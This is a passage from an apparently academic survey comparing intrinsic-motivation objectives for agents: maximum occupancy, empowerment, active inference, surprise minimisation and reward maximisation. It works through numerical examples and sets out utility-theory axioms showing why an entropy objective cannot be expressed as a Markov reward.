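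MOP ranks these places differently. An agent that chooses evenly among its five actions gets 2.32 bits of action entropy per step in both the open grid and the random room. At $\beta = 0$ it has no preference between them, and at $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it prefers the random room, where unpredictable results add another 2.32 bits per step. A MOP agent also gains from actions that do nothing. Ten extra buttons with no effect would raise its maximum action entropy from 2.32 to 3.91 bits per step but leave its empowerment unchanged. A negative $\beta$ approximates empowerment because, at $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -1$, MOP's objective averages $H(A) - H(S'|A)$ per step, which is mutual information with $H(A)$ in place of $H(S')$.

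Klyubin and colleagues call the horizon $n$ the main free variable of their model. Chasing prey uses a predator's energy and so lowers its empowerment over a short horizon, but a successful hunt prolongs its life and raises its empowerment over a long one. A horizon can also be too long. In a ten-by-ten grid with no internal walls, 18 steps can take the agent from any cell to any other, so every cell scores 6.64 bits and the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an all-powerful agent finds no structure in the world to guide it. The body and world therefore determine the score only after someone has chosen a horizon that suits them.

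### How to compute it

In small worlds, researchers use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972. It begins by giving every action sequence the same probability. For each sequence $a$, it then measures how far the results of $a$ differ from the results the agent gets on average:

$$d(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\ln\frac{p(s'|s,a)}{\sum_b p(b)\,p(s'|s,b)}$$

The algorithm multiplies each $p(a)$ by $e^{d(a)}$, rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1, and repeats. The average of $d(a)$ is the current estimate of empowerment, and the algorithm stops when this estimate settles.

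Jung and colleagues describe a state with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one place and the last to another. If the agent chooses uniformly at random, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, because the agent nearly always ends up in the same place. On the first pass, the last action has $d = \ln 100$, so its weight becomes $0.01 \times 100 = 1$. The other 99 actions each have a weight of $0.01/0.99$, for a total of 1. After rescaling, the last action has a probability of 1/2 and the mutual information is 1 bit, the correct value for two distinct results. One pass is always enough when each action's result is certain, but noisy results usually require more.

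The algorithm has to consider every sequence of actions, and with five actions there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly 10 million of ten. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls channel capacity "notoriously expensive to compute". In a continuous world, an agent that could set a position and read it back with perfect precision could store unlimited information in it, so its empowerment would be infinite. Researchers therefore assume some noise in the agent's movements or sensors.

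With noise in place, they can approximate the world near the agent's current course by a linear one. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses this method. It treats the final state as a linear function of the actions plus Gaussian noise, which splits the problem into independent channels, one for each direction in which the actions can push the state. The total capacity is

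$$\sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+g_iP_i)$$

where $P_i$ is the power (the average squared size of the action) that goes into direction $i$, and $g_i$ measures how strongly that direction responds compared with the noise. A limit on total power keeps the answer finite. A procedure called water-filling spends the power on the most responsive direction first, and moves on to weaker ones only if the budget is large enough. Suppose two directions have gains of 1 and 1/4 and the total power is 3. Spending everything on the stronger one gives 1 bit, while an even split gives 0.89. The method is fast, but it is accurate only while the actions are small enough for the linear approximation to hold.

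Another approach is to train a neural network to guess, from the result, which action the agent took. If $q(a|s')$ is the probability that the network gives to action $a$ after result $s'$, then

$$I(A;S') \ge H(A) + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(a|s')]$$

This is a variational lower bound, and it becomes exact when the network's probabilities are correct. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, and each action produces its usual result 90% of the time and the other action's result 10% of the time. The true mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the network assigns 90% probability to the likelier action, the bound equals this value, but if it assigns 99%, the bound falls to 0.32 bits. A badly trained network can therefore make an agent seem to have less control than it has.

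### Why empowerment does not add up, and why agents climb it greedily

Choosing uniformly among five actions twice gives a path entropy of $2.32 + 2.32 = 4.64$ bits. In the open grid, empowerment is 2.32 bits for one step but only 3.70 for two, because different paths can end in the same cell, as north then east and east then north do. The gap widens with the horizon. An agent can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ cells in $n$ steps, so ten-step empowerment is 7.79 bits, while the path entropy of ten uniform choices is 23.2 bits.

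Looking more steps ahead can even reduce empowerment. Jung and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions, where one state is absorbing. From one of the other states, the effective number of choices (2 to the power of the empowerment in bits) rises from 1.71 at one step to 2.17 at two, then falls to 2.02 at five. Undiscounted path entropy can't fall as steps are added, because each step contributes zero or more. Standard empowerment isn't a sum of per-step terms, so it lacks the Bellman equation that MOP relies on.

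The problem comes from looking only at the final state. *Goal Revelation* instead measures the agent's influence over its whole trajectory and lets the agent react to what it sees along the way. This version adds up, over all steps, the information that the actions so far carry about the current state, given the earlier states. Two steps in the open grid are then worth 4.64 bits, the same as the path entropy, because the cells the agent visits reveal both of its moves. The random room still scores 0. MOP therefore differs from the usual form of empowerment in additivity, and from both forms in how it treats randomness.

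Empowerment ranks states without saying how to reach them, as Klyubin and colleagues acknowledge. Following the distribution that achieves the maximum would not help, because in the open grid it would scatter the agent evenly over the 13 cells. The usual agent is greedy. It predicts the next state for each available action, computes the empowerment there, and takes the action with the highest expected empowerment. A controller that looked one step ahead to choose its action and another ten to compute empowerment balanced a pole on a cart. A designer could instead treat each state's empowerment as a reward and plan to maximize the discounted sum, but this requires computing every state's empowerment in advance. The greedy agent needs information only about its immediate surroundings, which suits the original aim of a local signal.

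Suppose a greedy agent with a two-step horizon starts in the corner of a large grid. As it moves away from the walls, the number of cells it can reach rises from 6 to 8, 11, 12 and finally 13. No neighbouring cell then scores higher than 13, so staying put is as good as moving. A MOP agent in the same place would keep moving, because its objective gives no credit for options it never uses.

An agent that greedily maximizes empowerment can also get trapped. From the centre of a three-by-three room with a narrow corridor leading out of one side, it can reach 10 cells in two steps. Inside the corridor it can reach only 5, so it stays in the room even if the corridor leads to an open field.

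### Ringstrom's self-preserving agent

An agent could avoid such traps by using empowerment only to choose its goals and a separate planner to reach them. Ringstrom (2022) designs such an agent in *Reward is not Necessary*. The agent has internal physiological states as well as a position, and it falls into an absorbing state if it fails to carry out the policies that sustain it. Neither its planner nor its choice of goals uses a reward signal.

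The planner solves what Ringstrom calls operator Bellman equations. Instead of a single value for each state, they produce an operator that maps the state and time at which a policy starts to the states and times at which it may finish. Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, develop a later version. Their example is a honey badger that has to bring honey and flowers to a friend, find the key to a mountain door, and keep itself hydrated. For action $a$ in state $x$, let $f_g$ be the probability that the action completes the goal and $f_c$ the probability that it breaks no constraint, such as staying alive. The best achievable chance of reaching the goal safely, $\kappa^*$, satisfies

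$$\kappa^*(x) = \max_a\Big[f_g f_c + (1-f_g)f_c\sum_{x'}P(x'|x,a)\,\kappa^*(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the chance of succeeding now, and the second is the chance of continuing safely and succeeding later. If several actions give the same chance of success, the planner takes the quickest.

Suppose the goal in Murphy's column of cells is to move down from cell 3, and any action in cell 1 or cell 2 kills the agent one time in ten. Then $\kappa^*$ is 1 in cell 3, 0.9 in cell 2 and 0.81 in cell 1. The reward of 1 gave the same values with $\gamma = 0.9$, but here they are the probabilities of completing the goal alive. The planner also records the probabilities of the other outcomes. An agent starting in cell 1 dies there with probability 0.10 and in cell 2 with probability 0.09.

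The badger can combine records like this. If it knows its chance of reaching the lake alive and its chance of getting from the lake to its friend, it can work out its chance of doing both. It can also use the time each trip takes to work out how much water it will have lost on arrival. An ordinary value function doesn't keep these details separate.

The agent chooses between goals using a valence function, which measures the change in empowerment from carrying out a policy. Suppose a thirsty badger could now bring about either of two outcomes before dying, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. After a drink, it could bring about any of eight outcomes, which would give it 3 bits. If it fetched honey first, it would be too dehydrated to bring about more than one outcome, which would leave it with 0 bits. Drinking has a valence of +2 and fetching honey a valence of −1, so the badger drinks, although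 nobody has attached a reward to water.

A defender of reward can point to the matching numbers in the column, since $\kappa^*$ here is also the value of a policy that earns 1 for completing the goal, with the chance of surviving each step in place of the discount factor. But Ringstrom and Schrater's case against reward is mostly practical. They argue that nobody knows how to split a reward-based value function into reusable parts for a problem as large as the video game *The Legend of Zelda*, and that their records of success and failure remain usable when the goals change. This is a good reason to plan without reward, but it doesn't show that the badger's goals can't be expressed as reward. Ringstrom's *Why Open-Ended Agency Should be Formalized on Hierarchical Empowerment-Gain Maximization* makes the stronger claim that reward maximisation is insufficient for open-ended agency because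 the control problems are too complex.

### Do people prefer control to variety?

People seem to care about control. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when highly empowered. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether children and adults distinguish control from mere variety.

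In their first study, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched three machines on a screen. Each machine had three slots, and a star placed in a slot came out as a new star. One machine always made stars of the same size. Another made large, medium or small stars to match the slot, and a third made them at random. If someone uses the slots equally often, entropy and mutual information rate the machines differently:

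| Machine | Entropy of star size | Information that the slot gives about size |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Matched to slot | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Random | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |

(Yiu and colleagues call the constant machine "purely controllable" because its output is dependable, but the choice of slot has no effect on it.)

The participants then had to make things they had not seen the machines make. When asked for an extra-small star, 46% of children and 81% of adults picked the new extra-small slot on the matched machine, compared with 33% expected by chance. They also made nine hats in three sizes, and children chose suitable slots 56% of the time and adults 87%. When they had to apply the pattern to brightness by making a dim light bulb, 48% of children and 69% of adults chose correctly, compared with 17% expected by chance.

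Yiu and colleagues also asked participants which machine they would keep. For work, "to make new things", 49% of children and 75% of adults chose the matched machine. For play, 31% of children and 59% of adults chose it, and the children's choices were spread almost evenly over the three machines. Both groups chose the random machine more often for play than for work.

The second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, used two machines whose stars varied in both size and brightness. On one machine the slot controlled the size and the brightness was random, and on the other the slot controlled the brightness and the size was random. After trying the machines with 18 stars, 45.5% of children and 63% of adults chose the right slot for an extra-large star, and 42% of children and 70% of adults chose the right one for an extra-bright star. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. When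 asked which machine they would keep to make bigger things, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the one that controlled size.

These results are good evidence that people can detect which of their actions control which outcomes, even when something else is varying at random, but weaker evidence that people want control for its own sake. Most of the tasks required a particular product, so anyone who wanted to give the right answer would use the machine that could reliably make it. The question about play is a better test of what people want when they have no task, and there the children showed no clear preference for control. Yiu and colleagues suggest that children may be especially sensitive to information gain, or that their answers may be noisier.

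Older experiments with infants, which Yiu and colleagues review, give more direct evidence. When researchers tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile, babies as young as three months kicked to make it move and varied their kicks. In related experiments, babies kept turning their heads to work a mobile or a set of lights even when they barely looked at the result. They smiled and cooed when the effect depended on what they did, but not when it happened regardless. The babies seemed to enjoy using their control, whereas an agent that maximised empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues define it would have no reason to kick once it knew it could move the mobile.

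## Active inference: preferences stated as expectations

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed active inference, which, unlike occupancy and empowerment, favours particular states for their own sake. These are the states that a creature of a given kind normally occupies. For example, human body temperature stays near 37°C, and the theory treats this as something the body expects. The agent acts to make such expectations come true and to reduce its uncertainty about the world.

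Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, argue that a living thing must keep its states within bounds to survive, and therefore must keep its long-run average surprise low. Here, the surprise of an outcome means $-\log p$, where $p$ is its probability under the agent's model, whether or not the agent feels anything. An agent can lower its surprise through perception or action. For example, someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can conclude that the heating is off, or turn it on. Exact surprise is usually too hard to compute, so the agent minimises an upper bound on it called variational free energy. To choose between actions, it needs a corresponding forecast for each action, called expected free energy.

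### Risk and ambiguity

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, define the expected free energy of a sequence of actions $\vec{a}$ as

$$G(\vec{a}) = \underbrace{D_{KL}\big[Q(\vec{s}\,|\,\vec{a})\,\|\,C(\vec{s})\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(\vec{s}|\vec{a})}\,H\big[P(\vec{o}\,|\,\vec{s})\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Here $Q$ is the distribution over states that the agent predicts if it takes those actions, and $C$ is the preference distribution, the one it would like those states to have. Risk is the relative entropy between the two, so it is zero when the predictions match the preferences exactly. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty about the observations $\vec{o}$ given the states, so it is high where the same state can produce many different observations.

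Suppose a creature can end up warm or cold, and its preference distribution assigns a probability of 0.9 to warm and 0.1 to cold. When it is warm, its senses always give the same reading. When it is cold, they give one of four equally likely readings, which is 2 bits of ambiguity.

| Action | Chance of ending up warm | Risk (bits) | Ambiguity (bits) | Expected free energy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
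| Enter a sound shelter | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Enter a leaky shelter | 0.9 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Look for a new shelter | 0.5 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| Stay outside | 0 | 3.32 | 2.00 | 5.32 |

The creature chooses the sound shelter only because of the ambiguity. If its senses worked as well in the cold as in the warmth, it would choose the leaky one. It is trying to match its preference distribution, in which it is warm nine times in ten, and being warm every time departs from that.

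Risk also equals the expected surprise of the predicted states under $C$ minus the entropy of those states. The leaky shelter adds 0.32 bits of expected surprise, but its uncertain outcome has 0.47 bits of entropy. Schwartenbeck and colleagues use this split to explain why people vary their choice of chocolate bar more than their choice of car. When outcomes are about equally good, the entropy term matters more, and the agent spreads its choices among them.

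### Where the preferences come from

Any reward function on states can be turned into a preference distribution. Da Costa and colleagues set $C(s) \propto e^{\lambda R(s)}$, where $R(s)$ is the reward and $\lambda$ (their $\beta$) measures how strongly the agent prefers higher reward. A reward of 1 for warm and 0 for cold gives the creature's preferences when $\lambda$ is about 2.2. Proponents of active inference nevertheless deny that the preference distribution is an arbitrary reward.

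Proponents of active inference explain preferences mainly by where they come from. Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe preferences as prior beliefs, some supplied by natural selection, such as the aversion to dehydration or low blood sugar, and others by experience. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* likewise equates the observations a creature prefers with those characteristic of it. On this view, a biologist could in principle work out an animal's preferences by studying how it stays alive. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) treats active inference, empowerment and MOP as forms of constrained entropy maximization. It goes further and calls a separate preference distribution "not a deep feature" of the theory. In one formulation, the agent's preferences come from the same model it uses for prediction, averaged over its actions.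 But Kiefer acknowledges that in computer models the preferences work much like an ad hoc reward function.

Proponents also argue that exploration follows from the mathematics, because preferences and uncertainty are both measured in bits. A theory based on expected utility has to add an exploration bonus and choose its weight. This advantage is limited because $\lambda$ also acts as a weight. If we double it, the creature's preference for warm rises from 0.9 to 0.988, and the sound shelter scores better even without ambiguity, at 0.02 bits against 0.18.

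The argument from origins is reasonable for an animal, whose ancestors survived by staying in certain states. A newly built robot has no such ancestors, so its designer has to specify the distribution or give the robot a way to learn it.

### The dark room

One objection to the idea that living things minimise surprise is that they would then find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss this objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The standard reply is that surprise depends on the agent's model. Schwartenbeck and colleagues point out that a person who stays in a dark room will starve, which is a very surprising state for a human being, however predictable the darkness is. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that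 a bat, however, might well expect to spend long periods in the dark.

Sun and Firestone revived the objection in 2020. They quote Klein's remark that someone lying in the dark could accurately predict that their hunger would get worse and that they would then die. If the person's only aim is to avoid prediction errors, it isn't clear why they should get up and eat.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that goals are high-precision predictions, meaning ones the agent holds with great confidence. Some are innate, and others come from habit or from parents and peers. A hungry animal confidently predicts a full stomach and eats to correct the error. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, describe this answer as a bias towards optimism. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, also from the free-energy tradition, rejects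 the label because an agent that normally lived in a dark room would also be acting on its expectations by staying there.

Suppose an animal's preference distribution gives being fed 0.95 and starving 0.05. If it stays in the dark room, it is certain to starve, so its forecast has no uncertainty, but the risk is 4.32 bits. If it leaves, it has an even chance of finding food, and the risk falls to 1.20 bits. It therefore leaves, even though it could predict its hunger perfectly by staying. The preference distribution drives this choice and, unlike a forecast, doesn't change in response to evidence. Schwartenbeck and colleagues state that these goal beliefs are fixed and don't depend on sensory input.

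The reply works mathematically, but an expectation that no evidence can revise looks a lot like a desire. In a later comment, Klein concludes that predictive theories arguably lack a satisfying account of motivation.

Another reply appeals to curiosity. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that an agent that minimises prediction error over the long term will take exploratory actions that lead it out of the room. When preferences apply to observations, expected free energy can be rearranged, as Kiefer shows, into

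$$G = -\mathbb{E}[\log C(o)] - \text{information gain}$$

An agent that is equally likely to be in either of two rooms gains 1 bit of information by switching on a light that reveals which one it is in, and gains none by sitting in the dark. Information gain therefore gives an ignorant agent a good reason to leave a dark room. But an agent that already knows what is outside would learn nothing by leaving, so only its preferences can give it a reason to go.

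*The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room problem as several worries, including whether the theory has any empirical content when stated very generally. Neither reply settles that worry, because we could explain almost any behaviour by choosing a suitable preference distribution afterwards. The theory makes a testable prediction about an animal only if someone specifies the animal's preferences in advance.

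### Familiar states and rare ones

The dark room is a practical problem for an agent that minimises surprise without fixed preferences. Inspired by Friston's work, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) built such an agent in *SMiRL* ("surprise minimizing reinforcement learning"). During an episode, the agent fits a probability model $p_\theta$ to the states it has visited so far, and its reward for reaching state $s$ is $\log p_\theta(s)$, so its history takes the place of a preference distribution. The reward for a state changes as the model changes, so the policy also receives the model's parameters and the number of steps taken.

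Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that this agent may do well in a stable environment by doing almost nothing, so they concentrated on unstable environments, where disruptive things happen unless the agent prevents them. In Tetris, where falling pieces keep filling the board, the agent played almost perfectly after 3,000 rounds of training and didn't die, matching an agent trained on the game's own penalty for dying. It also learned to dodge fireballs in the shooting game Doom and to steady a simulated humanoid at the edge of a cliff. Agents that sought novelty made increasingly varied patterns of Tetris blocks, and their humanoids jumped off the cliff.

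In another experiment, enemies chased the agent through a maze with a safe room at the far end, and the doors moved between episodes. The surprise-minimising agent didn't explore enough to find the room. With a bonus for visiting new states, it learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early on in return for much less later. This passes James's test, since the agent reached the same end by a different route each time, but it needed the novelty bonus to do so.

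MOP rewards improbable events, whereas surprise minimisation penalises them. An event with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30 nats to a MOP agent's score and subtracts the same amount from a surprise-minimising agent's. An event with a probability of 1 scores 0 for both, which is the worst possible score for MOP and, when the states are discrete, the best possible score for surprise minimisation. If an episode continued after death in an unchanging state, the surprise-minimising agent's surprise would fall at every step.

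SMiRL and MOP measure different probabilities, though, so their objectives are not exact opposites. SMiRL's reward depends on how often similar states have occurred in the episode, while MOP's depends on how improbable an action and its result are given the agent's current state. An agent that wandered at random around one small room could have high action entropy without leaving familiar states. Expected free energy includes terms of both signs, counting surprise under the preference distribution against a plan and entropy in the predicted states in its favour.

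### When active inference amounts to reward

Da Costa and colleagues prove that reward maximisation is a limiting case of active inference. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the preference distribution concentrates on the states with the highest reward. The sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy then also has the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie for the highest expected reward, the agent picks one that maximises the entropy of future states.

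An agent that fixes its actions in advance can earn less reward than one that responds to what it observes. Suppose one door leads with equal probability to a red room, where the left lever brings a reward, or a blue room, where the right lever does. A second door leads to the reward 60% of the time, whichever lever the agent pulls. An agent that looks at the room before choosing a lever will always succeed through the first door. But the standard version of active inference evaluates sequences chosen in advance, and "first door, left lever" succeeds only half the time, so the agent takes the second door. Da Costa and colleagues show that the standard version is guaranteed to maximise reward only when planning one step ahead. A newer version, sophisticated inference, assumes that the agent will choose again in each state it reaches, and it maximises reward over any finite number of steps.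 Both results require the agent to know the transition probabilities and, where states are hidden, to infer them exactly.

These theorems show that active inference can reproduce a reward maximiser, but not that every active-inference agent is one. With clear senses and $\lambda = 2.2$, the creature strictly prefers the leaky shelter to both certain warmth and certain cold. A reward that depends only on the state could not produce this preference, because the expected reward of a mixture of warmth and cold lies between the rewards of the two.

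Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove two further results for worlds in which the agent can see the state. First, an agent that minimises expected free energy has a deterministic optimal policy. At the last step, a policy's expected free energy is the average of the values for its actions. An average can't be lower than the lowest value in it, so always taking the action with the lowest value is optimal. The same argument applies to each earlier step. Choosing at random can be optimal only between actions that tie for the lowest value. A MOP agent is different because its objective includes the entropy of the choice itself.

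The second result adds discounting and assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes. The entropy of the next state is then zero, so expected free energy at each step reduces to $-\log C(s')$. Minimising it is the same as maximising an ordinary reward of $\log C(s')$, which is extrinsic by the dependence criterion. If the agent also prefers all living states equally and death much less, it behaves exactly like a survival-reward agent. For example, if it gives each of four living states a probability of 0.24 and death 0.04, the rewards are $-1.43$ for being alive and $-3.22$ for being dead. Adding 3.22 to both and dividing by 1.79 turns them into 1 and 0 without changing which policy is best.

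The equivalence with survival reward depends on those uniform preferences. In a deterministic world, an agent that preferred warm states to cold ones would still maximise a reward, but that reward would be higher in warm states. An experiment that compares MOP with an active-inference agent in such a world is in effect comparing MOP with a survival reward if the agent has uniform preferences.

### Randomness from inference

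One reply to the charge of determinism is that an active inference agent infers its policy as well as the state of the world. It assigns each plan a probability proportional to $e^{-\rho G}$, where $\rho$ is the precision, or confidence, of its beliefs about what to do. Da Costa and colleagues note that the agent will explore at random if it samples its actions from this distribution instead of taking the most probable one. With $\rho = 1$ and $G$ in nats, the creature in the table would enter the sound shelter 43% of the time, enter the leaky one 42%, look for a new one 14% and stay outside 1%. At $\rho = 4$, it would look for a new shelter less than 1% of the time.

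Schwartenbeck and colleagues add that the agent can infer the best value for precision, so it need not be set arbitrarily. They report that updates to precision resemble dopamine activity in the brain. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, in their 2026 comparison with MOP, set the precision themselves instead of having the agent infer it.

Sampling makes the agent's behaviour variable, so the determinism proof doesn't apply to it, but the agent still places no value on having a choice. MOP gives a state a bonus for having more good actions. In Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's version of active inference, the expected free energy of a state is a plain average over its actions, so several equally good actions are worth no more than one. If the sampling agent preferred two rooms equally, it would move about freely in a room with four actions, but it would have no reason to choose that room over one with a single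 action.

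## The reward view, and whether an entropy objective is itself a reward

A defender of reward may object that an agent that maximises entropy is still maximising a number. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues themselves call the occupancy of the next action and state an "intrinsic, immediate reward". If entropy is just an unusual reward, MOP is a proposal about which reward to use and leaves the standard theory unchanged.

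### The case for reward

According to Sutton's reward hypothesis, everything we mean by "goals and purposes" can be expressed as maximising reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out how ambitious this is when combined with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, anyone who finds a good enough way to maximise reward has built AI.

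David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed in "Reward is enough" (2021) that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. On this view, curiosity needs no objective of its own. An agent that never explored a complicated world would miss most of the reward in it, so an agent that is good at getting reward will explore.

The reward view seems to leave out animals that explore when they have nothing to gain. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto answer that evolution selects for fitness, roughly survival and reproduction. Animals can't observe their own fitness, so they learn from reward signals in their nervous systems, and selection keeps the signals that lead to the fittest animals.

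Suppose a species lives among nuts that are empty until autumn. An animal that finds only eating rewarding will learn to ignore nuts in the summer, and will have to learn to crack them when food is already short. An animal that also enjoys cracking shells will waste some effort in summer but be skilled by autumn. If the second animal leaves more offspring, the enjoyment spreads. Cracking shells is then rewarding in itself, and it became so because enjoying it helped the animal's ancestors survive.

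Unlike a simple reward theory, this account explains why a fed, watered and safe animal keeps playing. Kiefer describes MOP as reversing this account, treating rewarding states as a means to keep exploring. The two accounts should make different predictions about a population that lived for many generations in a place where exploring never helped anyone survive or breed. The evolutionary account predicts that the drive to explore would weaken, while MOP gives no reason to expect that.

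The evolutionary account doesn't restrict the form of the signal that the animal learns from. If erratic movement helped prey escape, selection could favour a signal that increases with randomness. An animal could therefore have an entropy objective because that objective raised fitness. Whether the objective would be a reward in the technical sense is a mathematical question that can be answered using a very small environment.

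### Two actions in one state

Suppose a world has one state and two actions, left and right, and both actions return the agent to the same state. The agent goes left with probability $p$ at every step. A Markov reward has to assign a fixed number to each action, $r_L$ and $r_R$, so the value of the policy is

$$V(p) = \frac{p\,r_L + (1-p)\,r_R}{1-\gamma}$$

This is a straight line as a function of $p$. If left gives more reward, the best policy always goes left, and if right gives more, it always goes right. If they give the same reward, the line is flat and all policies are equally good. In all three cases, a policy that never varies is among the best.

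For a MOP agent with $\alpha = 1$, the value is

$$V(p) = \frac{-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, always going left is worth 0, going left nine times in ten is worth 3.25 nats, and choosing evenly is worth 6.93. The even mixture is strictly the best, and no choice of $r_L$ and $r_R$ can reproduce this ranking, because expected return is linear in the probability of going left and so can't be higher in the middle than at both ends.

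The same argument works in larger worlds. A policy's occupancy measure records how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the set of all occupancy measures as a many-sided solid whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Every Markov reward is a linear function on this solid, so it always has a maximum at a corner. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that a strictly convex penalty on the policy is also strictly convex in the occupancy measure. Action entropy is the negative of such a penalty, so it is strictly concave and has a single peak, which can lie far from any corner.

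*Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) states the general result that, for some worlds and some curved objectives, no fixed reward has exactly the same set of best occupancy measures as the objective. The word "exactly" is needed because a reward of 0 for everything makes the even mixture optimal, along with every other policy.

### How much of the objective escapes

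The two-action argument applies only to a signal that depends on the policy, and most of the proposed alternatives to reward don't use such a signal.

| Quantity | What determines each payment | Is it a Markov reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment of the next state | Transition probabilities and the horizon | Yes |
| Expected free energy, when the agent sees the state and chooses step by step | Transition probabilities and the preference distribution | Yes, with the sign reversed |
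| Familiarity of the state, as in SMiRL | The states visited so far | Only if the state includes a record of them |
| MOP's state entropy | Transition probabilities | Yes |
| MOP's action entropy | The policy | No |

Empowerment is an unusual reward function, but each state's empowerment stays the same whatever the agent does, so an agent that maximises the empowerment of the states it visits is an ordinary reward maximiser.

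Even action entropy contains an ordinary reward. In a state with $k$ actions,

$$H(A|s) = \ln k - D_{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\text{uniform}\big]$$

The term $\ln k$ depends only on the state, so it is an extrinsic reward by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' definition. An agent that received $\ln k$ at each step and nothing for entropy would value the junction's two rooms and death exactly as a MOP agent with the same discount factor does. It would also look for food when its energy was low, because a starved agent has only one action.

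The other term, which penalizes an agent for favoring some actions over others, is the relative-entropy objective that gives an agent no reason to avoid death. A defender of reward can therefore argue that the part of MOP that makes an agent seek food and safety is a reward. But no Markov reward can make an agent strictly prefer choosing at random once it is safe.

### The axiom that entropy breaks

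Expected reward is linear in the probabilities of outcomes because it is an average weighted by them. The usual justification for ranking uncertain prospects by an average comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Bowling and colleagues extend this theorem to agents that act over time. They add a fifth axiom and treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions.

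| Axiom | What it requires | Does entropy satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two distributions, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Yes |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Yes |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same share of C never changes which is better | No |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Yes |
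| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step $t$ before A and B multiplies the difference between them by $\gamma(t)$ | No |

Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward reproduces it. The discount factor in their theorem can vary between transitions. Without the fifth axiom there is still a reward, but it may depend on the whole history. The reward for a step is then the utility of the history after the step minus its utility before.

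Entropy satisfies completeness and transitivity because it gives every distribution a number, and continuity because that number changes smoothly as the mixture changes. But it violates independence. Suppose an agent that maximizes entropy makes a single choice between left and right, after which nothing else happens. Going left for certain and going right for certain both have zero entropy, so the agent is indifferent between them. Now mix each option equally with going left. The first mixture still goes left for certain, but the second is a coin toss between left and right, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. Independence requires the agent to be indifferent between the two mixtures, but the agent strictly prefers the coin toss.

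Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, explain why independence seems reasonable. In their argument, the coin has already landed but nobody has looked at it. On one side, an agent gets the same thing whatever it chooses, so its choice matters only if the coin landed on the other side, and it should choose as if it had. For the entropy agent, the coin decides between going left and going right, and the agent is indifferent between them, so its preference for the toss can't come from anything the toss leads to.

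An entropy-maximising agent values the outcome having been open. Whether this is irrational depends on whether an agent may care about openness. In an example familiar to economists, a parent with one sweet and two children doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than hand it to one of them. Most people find this sensible because the toss is fair. The agent has a similar preference for randomising, but not for reasons of fairness.

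Temporal γ-indifference fails for the same reason, because its formal statement compares mixtures. With $\gamma(t) = 1$, it requires indifference between two coin tosses, one between "$t$ then A" and B, the other between "$t$ then B" and A. Let A be a single history and B the same history with $t$ in front. The first toss then always gives B, while the second has two possible results and therefore more entropy.

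The part of the axiom that concerns time does not prevent entropy from being a reward. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a simpler axiom, memorylessness, which requires that putting the same step in front of two futures never changes which is better. Bowling and colleagues show that it can replace temporal γ-indifference if the discount may exceed 1. Entropy satisfies memorylessness because a step that is certain to happen adds no entropy to either future. Independence is therefore the only real obstacle.

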